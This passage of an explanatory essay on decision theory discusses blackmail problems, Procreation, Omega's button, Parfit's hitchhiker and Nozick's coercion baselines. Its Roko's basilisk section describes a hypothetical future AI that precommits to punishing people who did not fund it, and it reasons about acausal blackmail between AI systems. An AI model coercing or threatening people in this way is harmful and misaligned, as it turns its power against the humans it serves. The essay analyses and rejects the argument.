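$$\mathbb{E}(U\mid \text{policy of refusing})=-0.6\ \text{million}$$

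This updateless version of EDT needs no causal diagram and no supposition about what a function might have returned.

Choosing a policy first helps EDT with the letter because the letter itself creates the misleading correlation, but it does not stop EDT from managing the news in general. Suppose reckless investors tend both to refuse demands and to buy shares in badly run companies. If the agent does not know how reckless she is, a policy of refusing is bad news about her shares even before the message comes, so she might choose to pay. The smoking lesion problem has the same structure, and choosing a policy first does not help there either.

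An ordinary EDT agent can also see the advantage of refusing, if she considers it before learning whether the researcher wrote to her. At that point she would pay up to $99.6 million to bind herself to refuse. She would do so even after he has made his forecast, because binding herself would be evidence that he had forecast a refusal.

In a comment on Benya_Fallenstein's post, Demski noted that a forewarned EDT agent would send the researcher's emails to her spam folder and block his calls. He thought this was less pathological than paying, though still an odd way to manage the news. Benya_Fallenstein agreed and compared the agent to a CDT agent who, before Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast, pays to make herself unable to take both boxes.

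### The tickle defence and ratification

In the 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells developed a well-known defense of EDT against the smoking lesion. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, an agent can notice the desire (the "tickle") before she decides. The desire is already bad news about her arteries, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about them, so she may as well smoke.

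Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They call the smoking lesion badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it, partly because the agent has to be unsure of her own desires. They also argue that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated and her beliefs would be false. Benya_Fallenstein had a similar worry about using the case against an AI system, which would know its own utility function, and so preferred the stock-market case.

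In XOR Blackmail, the agent has no hidden desire to discover. Even if she knows exactly what she wants and believes, agents who get the letter and pay still have sound houses, while those who get it and refuse have termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the tickle defence doesn't help her and that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

Demski tried to state a version of the defence that would apply. The agent recognises that she is the sort who pays and infers that the researcher predicted this. When she considers refusing, she still assumes that he expected payment, so refusing is no longer evidence of a scandal. She therefore refuses, which contradicts the assumption that she pays. Demski found this reasoning implausible, because an agent who conditions on refusing would probably consider a world in which the researcher had foreseen the refusal and written to her because there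 was a scandal.

He then described an agent who follows a "chicken rule", under which she performs a different act if she can prove which one she will perform. The rule prevents her from being sure in advance that she will pay. But she knows that the researcher has predicted her correctly, so refusing is still evidence of a scandal, and she pays.

A second proposal, ratification, comes from Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form. The agent supposes she has settled on an act and checks whether she would still prefer it to the alternatives. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, paying passes this test, because an agent who knows she will pay would still take refusing as evidence of termites. She refuses only if she assigns paying a probability of exactly zero, because then she can't evaluate it. They cite Joyce's complaint that EDT can't be the right theory of choice if it works only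 for agents whom somebody has already convinced they will choose the best act.

This verdict on ratification depends on the predictor forecasting what the homeowner does, not just what she decides, because Jeffrey's test allows for her deciding one thing and doing another. Suppose the predictor forecasts only decisions. If she has decided to pay and receives the letter, her house is sound, and failing to pay by a slip would save her $1,000, so paying fails the test. If she has decided to refuse and receives the letter, she has termites and paying would only add to her losses, so refusing passes. But the letter refers to whether she will actually pay, so the predictor must be forecasting her action.

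An evidentialist who used either defence to avoid paying would probably also lose the million dollars in Newcomb's problem that made EDT attractive in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares note that both defences can be used to make an EDT agent smoke, but that she then takes two boxes. According to Benya_Fallenstein, she pays the researcher by the same mechanism that leads her to take one box.

### What an evidentialist can still say

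The case may not make sense for an agent who knows her own policy, because she can infer from the letter whether her house has termites before she acts. If she is certain that she will pay, the letter proves that her house is sound, so she seems to have no reason to send anyone $1,000. If she is certain that she will refuse, the letter proves that she has termites, and paying won't remove them.

This is good advice, but EDT doesn't give it. To conclude that she should keep her money, a payer has to imagine refusing while her house stays sound, and no one who refuses ever receives the letter when her house is sound. If she is certain she will pay, EDT cannot evaluate refusing. If she leaves even a tiny chance of refusing, and the predictor is perfect, refusing implies that her house has termites. The doubt does show how much the case depends on what an agent should believe when she supposes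 that she does something she knows she won't do. Demski drew the same lesson from his version of the tickle defence.

An evidentialist can also ask, as with the one-dollar demand, whose losses we are counting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 homeowners have termites. If all 1,000 are payers, 900 receive the letter and lose $1,000 each. If all are refusers, 100 receive it and lose $1,000,000 each. Payers do far better among those who receive the letter, but across all 1,000 homeowners they lose an average of $100,900, compared with $100,000 for refusers. A causal decision theorist will answer that the two groups of recipients are not comparable, because the payers' houses are sound and the refusers' are infested, and that paying only makes an owner $1,000 poorer in either kind of house.

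Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, are more sympathetic to the intuition behind EDT, which is that an agent who wants to know how well she would do by performing an act has reason to consider only worlds where she performs it. Lewis accused EDT of managing the news because it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but FDT also recommends taking one box and does not rank acts by their value as news. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore look for a case in which CDT and FDT agree with each other and disagree with EDT. XOR Blackmail is one, but they think their own case, Torture, is stronger because it needs no predictor.

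John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or a green light. Red appears 90 per cent of the time after tails and 10 per cent after heads. If he sees red in the first round, he can pay a dollar to make the second light red however the coin landed. In the second round, paying has no effect. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

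John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90 per cent confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, he should be less confident, because he may have rigged the light himself, which makes red weaker evidence of tails. Under EDT, he should pay, although paying doesn't affect the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to add false warnings to its real ones, so that each warning worries you less.

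Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, prefers to reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that would tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that it doesn't and don't want to argue over the definition, but they hold that paying in Torture is a mistake whatever we call it.

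Their argument assumes that the Relevance Limiting Thesis is false. According to the thesis, John's beliefs about the coin should depend only on the fact that he sees red at least once, not on the fact that he is seeing it now. His chance of torture would then be the same whether or not he pays, so EDT would recommend keeping his dollar. Most philosophers reject the thesis, and Isaacs and Levinstein also avoid the problem by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. Paying then lowers his chance of torture from 90 per cent to about 86.7 per cent, so EDT again recommends it.

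If the predictor works by simulating the homeowner, she may be the simulation. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, observes that this uncertainty makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless". The simulation sees the letter whether or not the predictor later sends it, so seeing the letter is weaker evidence about the house.

Whether this is enough to make an EDT agent refuse depends on the figures and on how she weighs the occasions on which she might be seeing the letter. Suppose she cares only about the real agent's losses and gives each occasion, simulated or real, equal weight. In the stock-market case, she refuses, because the expected cost is about 1.2 million if she refuses and about 100 million if she pays. But if one house in ten has termites, she still pays the $1,000, because her chance of having termites is 18 per cent if she refuses and 5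 per cent if she pays. If she instead accepts the Relevance Limiting Thesis, she refuses both demands, because a simulation would have seen the letter in any case and so seeing it gives her no evidence about the house.

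## Threats in which someone's existence is at stake

A homeowner who might be a predictor's simulation can't be sure that she has a house. An agent who follows UDT doesn't take even her own existence for granted. "I exist" is an observation, and she chooses her policy without updating on any observation. She therefore also considers worlds in which nobody created her, and worlds in which the nearest thing to her is a predictor's model. Those worlds affect her choice only if something in them, such as a forecast, depends on what she would do.

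In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the predictor tossed his coin a million years ago. It landed tails, so he left the sky blue, and he now asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it had landed heads, he would have turned the sky green, and history would have gone so differently that nobody now alive would have been born. He would then have given 10,000 dollars to whoever was living under the green sky, provided he predicted, without simulating the agent, that she would pay under a blue sky.

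The usual argument for paying is that she would have agreed to it before the toss, but here she has no earlier self who could have agreed, because she and everyone else have seen a blue sky all their lives. If she cares about the people under the green sky, she should still pay under UDT. If she would reason "I am conscious, so I exist, so the coin landed tails", the predictor in that world forecasts a refusal and the people there get nothing. But if she cares only about herself, she keeps her 100 dollars, since no version of her would receive the 10,000. Declining to update on her existence therefore does not settle how much she should value worlds in which she doesn't exist.

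### Whether the target might be the prediction

The suggestion that a target of blackmail may be only the blackmailer's forecast of her has a weaker and a stronger version. Soares and Fallenstein say only that she acts *as if* she can't tell whether she is real or a forecast. A LessWrong user called dxu, whom a reader quoted in a comment on *On Functional Decision Theory*, claimed, more strongly, that her own decision determines whether she is real or hypothetical.

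To test the argument by taking it literally, suppose the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail makes his forecast by running a conscious simulation of the agent, who cannot tell whether she is simulated. She cares only about the real agent's money, follows CDT and expects to pay. The message then appears both in the simulation and in reality, so she gives each a probability of one half. Paying costs the real agent $100 million in either case. Refusing costs $150 million if she is real but nothing if she is simulated, because her refusal then causes the researcher to hold back the virus. The expected cost of refusing is $75 million, so she refuses without considering policies or logical counterfactuals.

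It does less well in Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is 1,000 dollars and the threatened harm is a million dollars. As before, an agent who expects to pay assigns a probability of one half to being in the simulation. Paying costs 1,000 dollars and refusing costs 500,000 on average, so she pays, as she expected. A perfect predictor never sends the letter to a refuser, so an agent who expects to refuse can be certain that she is in the simulation. Refusing costs nothing there, so she refuses, as she expected. With one simulation and a perfect predictor, an agent who expects to pay has reason to change her mind only if the demand is more than half the harm. Under UDT and FDT, an agent refuses in both stories, whatever she expected to do.

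If the blackmailer does run simulations, Schwarz's certainty that he is real rather than simulated looks hard to defend. In the case of the one-dollar demand, the error rate is one in ten million. If the blackmailer simulates every target, ten million simulated refusers face the demand for each real refuser who does. Someone who knows that she will refuse should then be nearly certain that she is simulated, unless she can tell the difference.

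But a blackmailer could predict that the target would pay without simulating her, by proving it from her source code or relying on a psychological profile. In that case, she couldn't be his simulation. FDT can still recommend refusing if his prediction depends on how she decides, so the chance of being simulated can't be the general reason for its advice. Dxu's "hypothetical" version of the target doesn't help, because that version doesn't exist and so can't wonder about her situation.

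The green sky suggests a better way to understand the "as if". The target can be quite sure that she is real, but the blackmailer's forecast also depends on how she reasons. If she reasons "I am real, so I had better pay", the forecast will include that step too. This explains how her certainty could cost her money, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's complaint that the forecast is over by the time she chooses.

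### Schwarz's Procreation

Schwarz devised a case, Procreation, in which FDT's advice seems to make its followers miserable. An agent who follows FDT is deciding whether to have children, and she knows that having them would make her life miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If FDT advised against having children, he might well have had none, and she would not exist. She greatly values existing, even miserably, so Schwarz concludes that FDT tells her to have children.

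He gives no figures, but some illustrative ones show when the conclusion follows. Let a miserable life be worth 10 to her, a good life 30, and never existing 0. Let *p* be the chance that her father used the same procedure, and suppose that he would have had her anyway if he used a different one. If the procedure returns "have children", she exists and gets 10. If it returns "stay childless", she fails to exist with probability *p* and otherwise has a good life, which is worth 30(1 − *p*) on average. Having children is better when

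$$10>30(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

| *p* | Have children | Stay childless | FDT | CDT and EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | stay childless | stay childless |
| 2/3 | 10 | 10 | indifferent | stay childless |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 | have children | stay childless |

Under CDT and EDT, she takes her existence as given. Nothing she does now could cause her not to have been born, or be evidence that she wasn't, so she compares 30 with 10.

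Schwarz notes in passing that the advice slightly confirms itself, because if FDT recommends having children, her father's having had one is some evidence that he followed FDT. This matters if he might have stayed childless under another procedure. Suppose other procedures lead to a child only half the time. The threshold for her prior probability that he used FDT then drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Updating a prior of 1/2 on her having been born gives 2/3, so the threshold for her current probability is still 2/3.

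#### What never existing is worth

The result depends heavily on the zero. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes an expected-utility comparison, but the worlds without her are outcomes too. If we add 100 to the value of both kinds of life and leave non-existence at zero, having children is worth 110 and staying childless 130(1 − *p*), and the threshold falls to about 0.15. So she can't assign zero to non-existence as a mere convention. With *m* for the miserable life, *g* for the good one and *n* for never existing, having children is better when

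$$p>\frac{g-m}{g-n}$$

If never existing is worth 5 to her, *p* has to exceed 0.8. If it is worth 10, the same as a miserable life, no probability is high enough.

It is hard to say what *n* should be. Most people are glad to be alive and would give up a great deal to avoid dying, but they already have lives and plans that death would interrupt. Procreation requires the agent to prefer, from a standpoint outside her own life, a world where she exists in misery to one without her. Schwarz stipulates this preference when he says that she highly values existing. A reader who finds FDT's advice absurd may be rejecting that value rather than holding fixed the fact that she already exists, and only the latter is an objection to FDT.

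She could also divide her values into a part for other people, which never updates, and a part for herself, which updates as she learns. Once she knows that she exists, the selfish part no longer counts the worlds without her, and she stays childless for her own sake. But she may then depart from the policy she would have chosen by her prior. Suppose a counterfactual mugger asks for 100 dollars on tails and offers 101 on heads. An agent who never updates pays, because the policy gains 50 cents on average. An agent who has seen tails refuses if she cares even slightly less (about 1 per cent) about herself in the heads world.

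#### Objections to the case

Several readers of *On Functional Decision Theory* denied that Procreation is possible. One argued in January 2019 that the father's having children for fear of not existing makes sense only if his own father had reasoned the same way, and so on back through the family. The first member of the line had no such reason and would have stayed childless, so none of the others could exist. James, the reader who defended FDT in October 2022, made the related point that the father's existence did not depend on the choice in the way the child's does.

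Schwarz replied that he had said only that the child has reason to believe the father faced the same choice, not that the father actually faced it. That seems enough to rescue the case. The first FDT follower in the family had a father who used some other procedure, but the follower need not have known this. If he put the chance that they shared a procedure above 2/3, he had children, and his descendants can reason in the same way. The regress undermines the case only if everyone in the line is certain which procedure each of their ancestors used.

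A comment from January 2022 raised a different problem, that followers of the two theories do not face the same choice. A CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none, so the comparison favours CDT from the start. A CDT agent whose father followed FDT gets 30, but only because her father accepted a miserable life. If each father instead used the same theory as his child with probability *p* = 0.9, possible followers of CDT average 3 and possible followers of FDT average 10. Schwarz had written that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. These averages provide one, but he could fairly object that they count people who were never born.

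#### Creation on condition of obedience

Nobody threatens anyone in Procreation, but we can replace the father with someone who makes demands. Suppose a creator makes an agent only if he predicts that she will do a lifetime of unpleasant work for him. Her life is worth 10 to her if she works and 30 if she doesn't, and never existing is again worth 0.

Under CDT, she would refuse once she existed, because the creator couldn't undo his decision. He foresees this and doesn't create her. Unlike the target of Counterfactual Blackmail, she couldn't have precommitted, because she didn't exist before he decided. Under UDT, she works if the creator is a perfect predictor, since a policy of working is worth 10 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If he mistakenly creates refusers with probability *q*, refusing is worth 30*q*, so she works only when *q* is below one third. Procreation has the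 same threshold, with 1 − *p* in place of *q*.

A blackmailer who expects the target to refuse leaves her alone, which is what she wants, but a creator who expects her to refuse doesn't create her. Whether that is a loss to her depends on *n*. If she would rather not exist than work for him, under UDT she should refuse him too.

### Omega's button

An agent who doesn't update on her existence may refuse some actions that would bring about a world with her in it, as a case posted on LessWrong shows. "Omega" is the forum's usual name for a very powerful and honest predictor.

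Omega abducted a woman and some of her friends in 2014 and put them into suspended animation. It wakes her in 2100 and hands her a box with a red button. If she presses it, Omega will slowly torture her and her friends to death. If she doesn't, they can live more or less normal lives. Omega explains that one of two things is true:

- humanity has flourished with the help of superintelligent machines, and Omega predicted that she would press the button;
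- humanity has wiped itself out, and Omega predicted that she would not.

In any other situation, Omega would have woken her at the same time without giving her the button. If humanity is extinct, Omega will not let the group restart it.

Suppose the two histories are equally likely beforehand and Omega's predictions are wrong 1 per cent of the time. Let humanity's survival have a value of 1,000 and the torture a value of −1. If she updates in the most obvious way on the fact that she is holding the button, pressing it makes her 99 per cent confident that humanity survived, and not pressing it makes her 99 per cent confident that it didn't.

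| | Expected value by her prior | Expected value after updating on the button |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 499.5 | 989 |
| Don't press | 500 | 10 |

Humanity's fate was settled without reference to her, so she cannot save it by letting Omega torture her, even though pressing scores better in the right-hand column. Her policy affects when she receives the button, which is mostly when humanity has survived if she would press and mostly when it has died out if she would not. The chance of survival is one half under either policy, so pressing only adds torture in half of all cases, which is the difference of 0.5 in the left-hand column. UDT therefore recommends not pressing. CDT does too, because pressing has no effect on history, while EDT recommends pressing for the same reason that it recommends paying in XOR Blackmail.

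In this case, the existence of the version of her who holds the button is at stake. One might try to keep the ordinary habit of updating by treating it as a matter of what she cares about. She would still consider the worlds where nobody hands her a button possible, but would give them a value of zero because the person now choosing isn't in them. Pressing is then worth 494.5 and not pressing 5, half the figures in the right-hand column, so she still presses. Someone could have such values, but hardly anyone is selfish enough to be indifferent to whether humanity survived in any world where Omega had woken her without the button.

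In Procreation, by contrast, her policy affects whether she gets something she values, because her father's decision depends on the procedure they share. Humanity's survival doesn't depend on her procedure. Under UDT she considers every possible world in both cases, but when she compares policies, she counts only the outcomes that would differ between them.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat of this kind reverses the positions, so that the target exists and the threatener does not yet. A LessWrong user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the main passage and much of Yudkowsky's response. The argument was later named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument is supposedly dangerous.

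Roko wrote about an AI system that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had developed further morally. Such a system would prevent enormous harm, so building it earlier would serve its goal better. Roko suggested that it might therefore commit itself to punishing anyone who had known about the risks to humanity's survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more. He thought that those who had considered the argument were in most danger, because they were better able to work out what the system would do. Roko concluded that nobody should build such a system, though many later accounts present his argument as an appeal for donations.

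#### What punishing afterwards could gain

The Alignment Forum article reduces the argument to two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob and knows his source code exactly. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that someone will one day run Bob, she faces his threat even though he never sends her a message.

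By the time Bob runs, Alice has already decided. If he follows CDT, he sees that punishing her would use up resources and change nothing, so he doesn't punish her. Alice can see this in his code, so she ignores him. If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he may notice that Alice decided by working out what his procedure would do, so her decision depended on its output. Punishing is then part of a policy that might have brought him the money. If Bob also declines to update on his own existence, he takes into account the worlds in which nobody built him, or built him later, and credits a policy of punishing with making those worlds less likely. His reasoning then resembles that of the woman in Procreation, who accepts being worse off for the sake of having come to exist.

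Whether such a policy is worthwhile for Bob depends on how people respond to it. Suppose he gains 100 units of utility from a contribution and loses 1 from punishing someone. If he threatens a hundred people and one contributes out of fear, he gains 100 and loses 99 by punishing the rest. If everybody ignores him, he loses 100 and gains nothing. Bob therefore has no reason to punish anyone if everyone's policy is to ignore such threats, and if his policy responds to theirs, he won't. But he might find punishment worthwhile even if very few people gave in. Ignoring him then fully protects a person only if he can distinguish her from those few and has no reason to make an example of her.

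Bob would do even better if people believed he would punish them but he never did, since he would get the same contributions without the effort of punishing anyone. He has a reason to carry out the threat only if Alice knows him well enough to detect such a bluff. In the story she does, because she has his exact source code. Nobody has the source code of a superintelligent system that might exist decades from now, and hearing Roko's argument doesn't give anyone equivalent knowledge of it.

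#### What Yudkowsky said

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in an angry comment, written partly in capitals, then deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. He told Roko not to think about such blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, so many readers concluded that he believed the argument. In the same comment, however, he wrote that there was an obvious equilibrium in which you "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail" (blackmail without any causal contact between the parties) while accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides. He admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally. He also expected that a friendly AI would cancel out whatever people did under the influence of real blackmail, leaving the blackmailer nothing to gain.

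In a fuller account on Reddit in 2014, he wrote that the most obvious obstacle is that a future agent gains nothing by carrying out the threat. But he acknowledged that this is a causal argument, and that most objections to CDT's advice in the prisoner's dilemma, including those from his own theory, also apply to it. He therefore relied on a second obstacle, the knowledge that Alice needs. As far as he could tell, nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

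The second obstacle is the stronger reply for anyone who accepts TDT or UDT. But it depends on what people happen to know, so it would not protect two AI systems that could read each other's code. They would have to rely on a policy of ignoring threats.

Yudkowsky later called his outburst foolish. He said he had never thought Roko's version was correct, and that a system acting on humanity's considered values would not torture people for having heard an idea. But he feared that some variant might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up when reading about the idea could benefit nobody. Roko had also reported that one person was having terrible nightmares about it. The ban backfired because it drew attention to the post and kept LessWrong's users from explaining in public why they rejected it.

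#### Later accounts

In 2014, the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Its article said that anyone committed to timeless decision theory (TDT) makes the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, because the AI would see that blackmail works on that person. The argument assumes, without showing it, that a follower of TDT gives in. An agent who can see that her decision influences whether a blackmailer has a motive to threaten her has a reason to refuse that a CDT agent lacks. The article also claimed that at least some LessWrong members accepted the premises. According to the Alignment Forum account, neither *Slate* nor the other outlets that repeated this claim offered any evidence beyond the moderators' behaviour, and most commenters on Roko's post had rejected his reasoning at once.

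People often compare the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. In both, a person makes a small sacrifice now to avoid a vast punishment later. But a policy of ignoring Bob can remove his motive to punish, because that motive depends on how he predicts people will respond. Pascal's God does not punish unbelievers on the basis of such a prediction, so ignoring him would not remove his motive. The basilisk is therefore a weaker reason to comply than Pascal's wager.

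The Alignment Forum article says that nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail, or in what circumstances one would, and that nobody has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium. It advises committing credibly to never giving in. This is simpler than UDT's policy, which sometimes recommends paying fallible blackmailers, but it suits a threatener who acts only if he expects the threat to work. Yudkowsky's rule also requires Alice to tell blackmail from trade, which is difficult because Bob's code contains both an offer and a threat: it rewards her if she pays and harms her if she doesn't.

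## Paying a rescuer but not a blackmailer

Distinguishing blackmail from trade matters even more when refusing a trade can mean death. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him, but he can't make her pay once they arrive. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, he detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and dying would be as bad for her as losing a million dollars.

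If she follows CDT, she will see nothing to gain by paying once she is safe in the city. If she follows EDT, she will also keep the money, because being $1,000 poorer would be bad news. An agent who knows this about herself can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves her to die. The sums are the same in Mechanical Blackmail, but there followers of both theories pay. Most people would advise paying the rescuer and refusing the blackmailer.

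An agent who follows UDT or FDT asks in each case which policy leaves her better off on average. Yudkowsky says TDT solves the same rescue problem. Suppose the driver and the blackmailer each misjudge one person in 10,000.

| | Payers | Refusers | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | rescues 99.99% | rescues 0.01% | $1,100 | $999,900 | pay |
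| Blackmailer | threatens 99.99% | threatens 0.01% | $1,000 | $100 | refuse |

Being a payer makes both the rescue and the threat more likely, but she wants the rescue and doesn't want the threat.

With *D* as the price, the earlier rule for blackmail also covers the driver if *h* is the chance that a refuser suffers the harm *H*. If payers always escape it by paying, refusing is the better policy when

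$$hH<D$$

For the driver, *h* is close to one, and for the blackmailer it is close to zero.

The driver's mistakes matter much less than the blackmailer's. At the 99 per cent accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares give the driver, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $990,000, so paying him is still better. This holds as long as he is slightly more than 50 per cent accurate, whereas a blackmailer who was right 99 per cent of the time would be far too inaccurate to make refusing worthwhile.

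Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver has the same structure as leaving the thousand dollars behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Many philosophers would still pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one reason is that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. Moral feeling may also affect opinions about blackmail, since paying a blackmailer rewards a wrongdoer. The inequality leaves out gratitude and wrongdoing, so an agent who uses it may not need a concept of blackmail.

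### The gift of not blowing up your car

In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010), Nesov asked whether "blackmail" refers to a real kind of decision problem or only to a feeling that certain demands provoke. People usually compare a proposal with a "default", which is roughly what happens if the other party does nothing strategic. A blackmailer leaves his target with two options, both worse for her than the default, and he prefers one of them. In a trade, the default is worse for her than the options she is offered.

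By the time she has to choose, however, the default is no longer available, and her remaining options look the same whether she faces a rescuer or a blackmailer. Suppose a man has put a bomb under her car and wants $1,000 not to set it off. He is threatening her if the baseline is an intact car and no payment, but if the baseline is a wrecked car, he is selling her something valuable, and sparing the car for free would be a gift. If she accepted the wrecked car as the baseline, she would pay anyone able to hurt her. But she would turn down trades that made her better off if she treated every seller as a blackmailer.

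One commenter under Nesov's post thought the answer was obvious, because the man could have left her alone. Nesov replied that once the man has made his demand, his leaving her alone is just as counterfactual as a flying monster handing her $1,000, and asked why the demand should be compared with one and not the other. The commenter answered that a convincing commitment to refuse would have kept the man away, but no commitment of any kind would have made the monster appear.

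This answer explains why the default matters to an updateless agent. She compares the demand with being left alone because a different policy could have led to that outcome. Nesov didn't dispute the intuition but wanted a formal account of which unreal situations an agent should consider. Logical counterfactuals don't supply that account in Retro Blackmail.

### Food for the starving and a price for staying married

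Several commenters tried to define the default without first deciding what the target should do. One suggested that the default is whatever burdens the other party least. Leaving a car alone is no burden, and neither is keeping one's own food. But a man who enjoys blowing up cars would rather do so than refrain, and most people would still call it blackmail if he asked for $10,000 to leave a car alone.

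Another suggestion was to consider what would have happened if the other party had never communicated. By this test, a merchant who sells food to a starving family counts as a trader whatever he charges, because they would starve without him. The commenter who raised this case disagreed, holding that it is extortion to charge a family so poor that the merchant ought to feed them for nothing.

The family's best policy depends instead on what the merchant would do for people he knew would never pay. Suppose paying would be as bad for them as losing 1,000 dollars, and starving as bad as losing a million. If he would feed one such family in ten out of pity, *h* is 0.9 and they should pay. They should refuse only if he would feed more than 999 in 1,000. He may be wronging them, but they would probably starve if they refused.

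The same commenter argued that a wife who demands money for being faithful is extorting it, because she owes her husband fidelity anyway, but that a wife who wants a divorce, and would get one, may accept money to stay. The two cases also differ in a way that doesn't depend on duty. Without the demand for money, the first wife would have stayed faithful and the second would have left. A husband who knew which wife he had could follow the inequality, refusing the first and paying the second if the marriage was worth more to him than the money she asked for.

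In practice, a wife who means to leave and one who is bluffing may tell him the same thing. Suppose the marriage is worth $100,000 to him, she wants $20,000 to stay, and he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she would leave a husband who never pays. Refusing costs him $30,000 on average, which is more than she is asking for, so he should pay even though she is probably bluffing.

A third proposal, the closest to this reasoning, defines the default as what the other party would do if he thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. For example, a man sees a child drowning in a pond and asks a bystander for $1,000 to rescue the child. He is blackmailing the bystander if he would have saved the child without expecting money, and offering a trade if he doesn't care about children and would have walked on. Another commenter objected that nobody has said how an agent who doesn't respond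 to incentives behaves, so she might give away $1,000 by default. Policy choice avoids this difficulty by comparing two definite policies, paying and refusing.

The person who made the proposal also saw that it gives people a reason to become cruel. If a man really would let the child drown, his demand counts as an offer and the bystander should pay. But he might have become that sort of man only because he expected bystanders to pay.

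One commenter proposed a default from game theory, the equilibrium without threats, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own move. A player is being "too pushy" if announcing a threat makes her better off than in this equilibrium and the other player worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, both players defect and get 1. If the first player can also set off a bomb that kills them both, she can threaten to do so unless the second cooperates, and then defect herself. She gets 3 and he gets 0. The commenter had no answer for games with several equilibria, which include most bargaining, so the proposal doesn't settle the bargaining between the starving family and the merchant.

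### Nozick's two baselines

Philosophers had been arguing about defaults for decades, mostly in response to Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969). Kiener's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Coercion*, sets out the central idea. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, and an offer proposes to make her better off if she does. Nozick called the situation used for comparison the baseline, and distinguished a statistical baseline (what normally happens) from a moral one (what morality requires). When a robber says "your money or your life", the two baselines match, because people who keep their money don't normally get shot and nobody ought to shoot them.

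In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does *A*. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, which is that the slave isn't beaten at all. When the two conflict, Nozick uses the baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather have what morality requires, so the owner is threatening him.

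Nozick's rule can also select the statistical baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* retells his case of a drug dealer who usually charges an addict $20 but now says the addict must also beat someone up. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell no drugs, and compared with that, the new terms are an offer. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the rule makes that the baseline, and the new terms count as a threat.

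Using Nozick's classification to decide whether to comply can leave the victim worse off. If the owner would go on beating a slave who refused, a slave who never gives in to threats takes the beating and gains nothing. If *A* is less bad than a beating, he should do it, and he can still believe that the owner has no right to ask. Refusing makes sense if the owner started the daily beatings to have something to bargain with and would not have beaten a slave he knew would never bargain.

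Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as a baseline at all. According to *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, he gave the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", the situation as it would be without the proposer. This works for the merchant and for the man with the bomb. It is harder to apply to the marriage, because removing the wife also removes what the husband is trying to keep. If we remove only her demand, we have to know whether she would have stayed without it, which is what he was trying to find out.

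One could also ask whether the recipient would prefer that nobody had made the proposal. Sanchez discusses a case in which this test conflicts with the moral baseline. A government proposes to enforce only certain kinds of labour agreement. Since this is better than enforcing none, employers and workers have no reason to wish the government had not made the proposal. But if governments ought to enforce all labour agreements, the proposal is coercive by the moral baseline.

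Nesov's "current guess" in the comments resembles the preference test. He suggested that an agent is being blackmailed when she wishes the situation weren't happening and her correct response is whatever makes it least probable. A blackmail target gives something up to make a better outcome more likely, whereas an agent in counterfactual mugging gives something up to make an unreal outcome better. This description fits the refuser in Mechanical Blackmail, but another commenter objected that it also fits the blackmailer. A man who commits to a ruinous nuclear strike unless his enemy gives in is also accepting a terrible outcome to make it improbable. Nesov answered that the blackmailer can also choose not to threaten anyone, which the target can't do for him. The commenter asked for a worked example, and the discussion ended without one.

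### When the rescuer caused the danger

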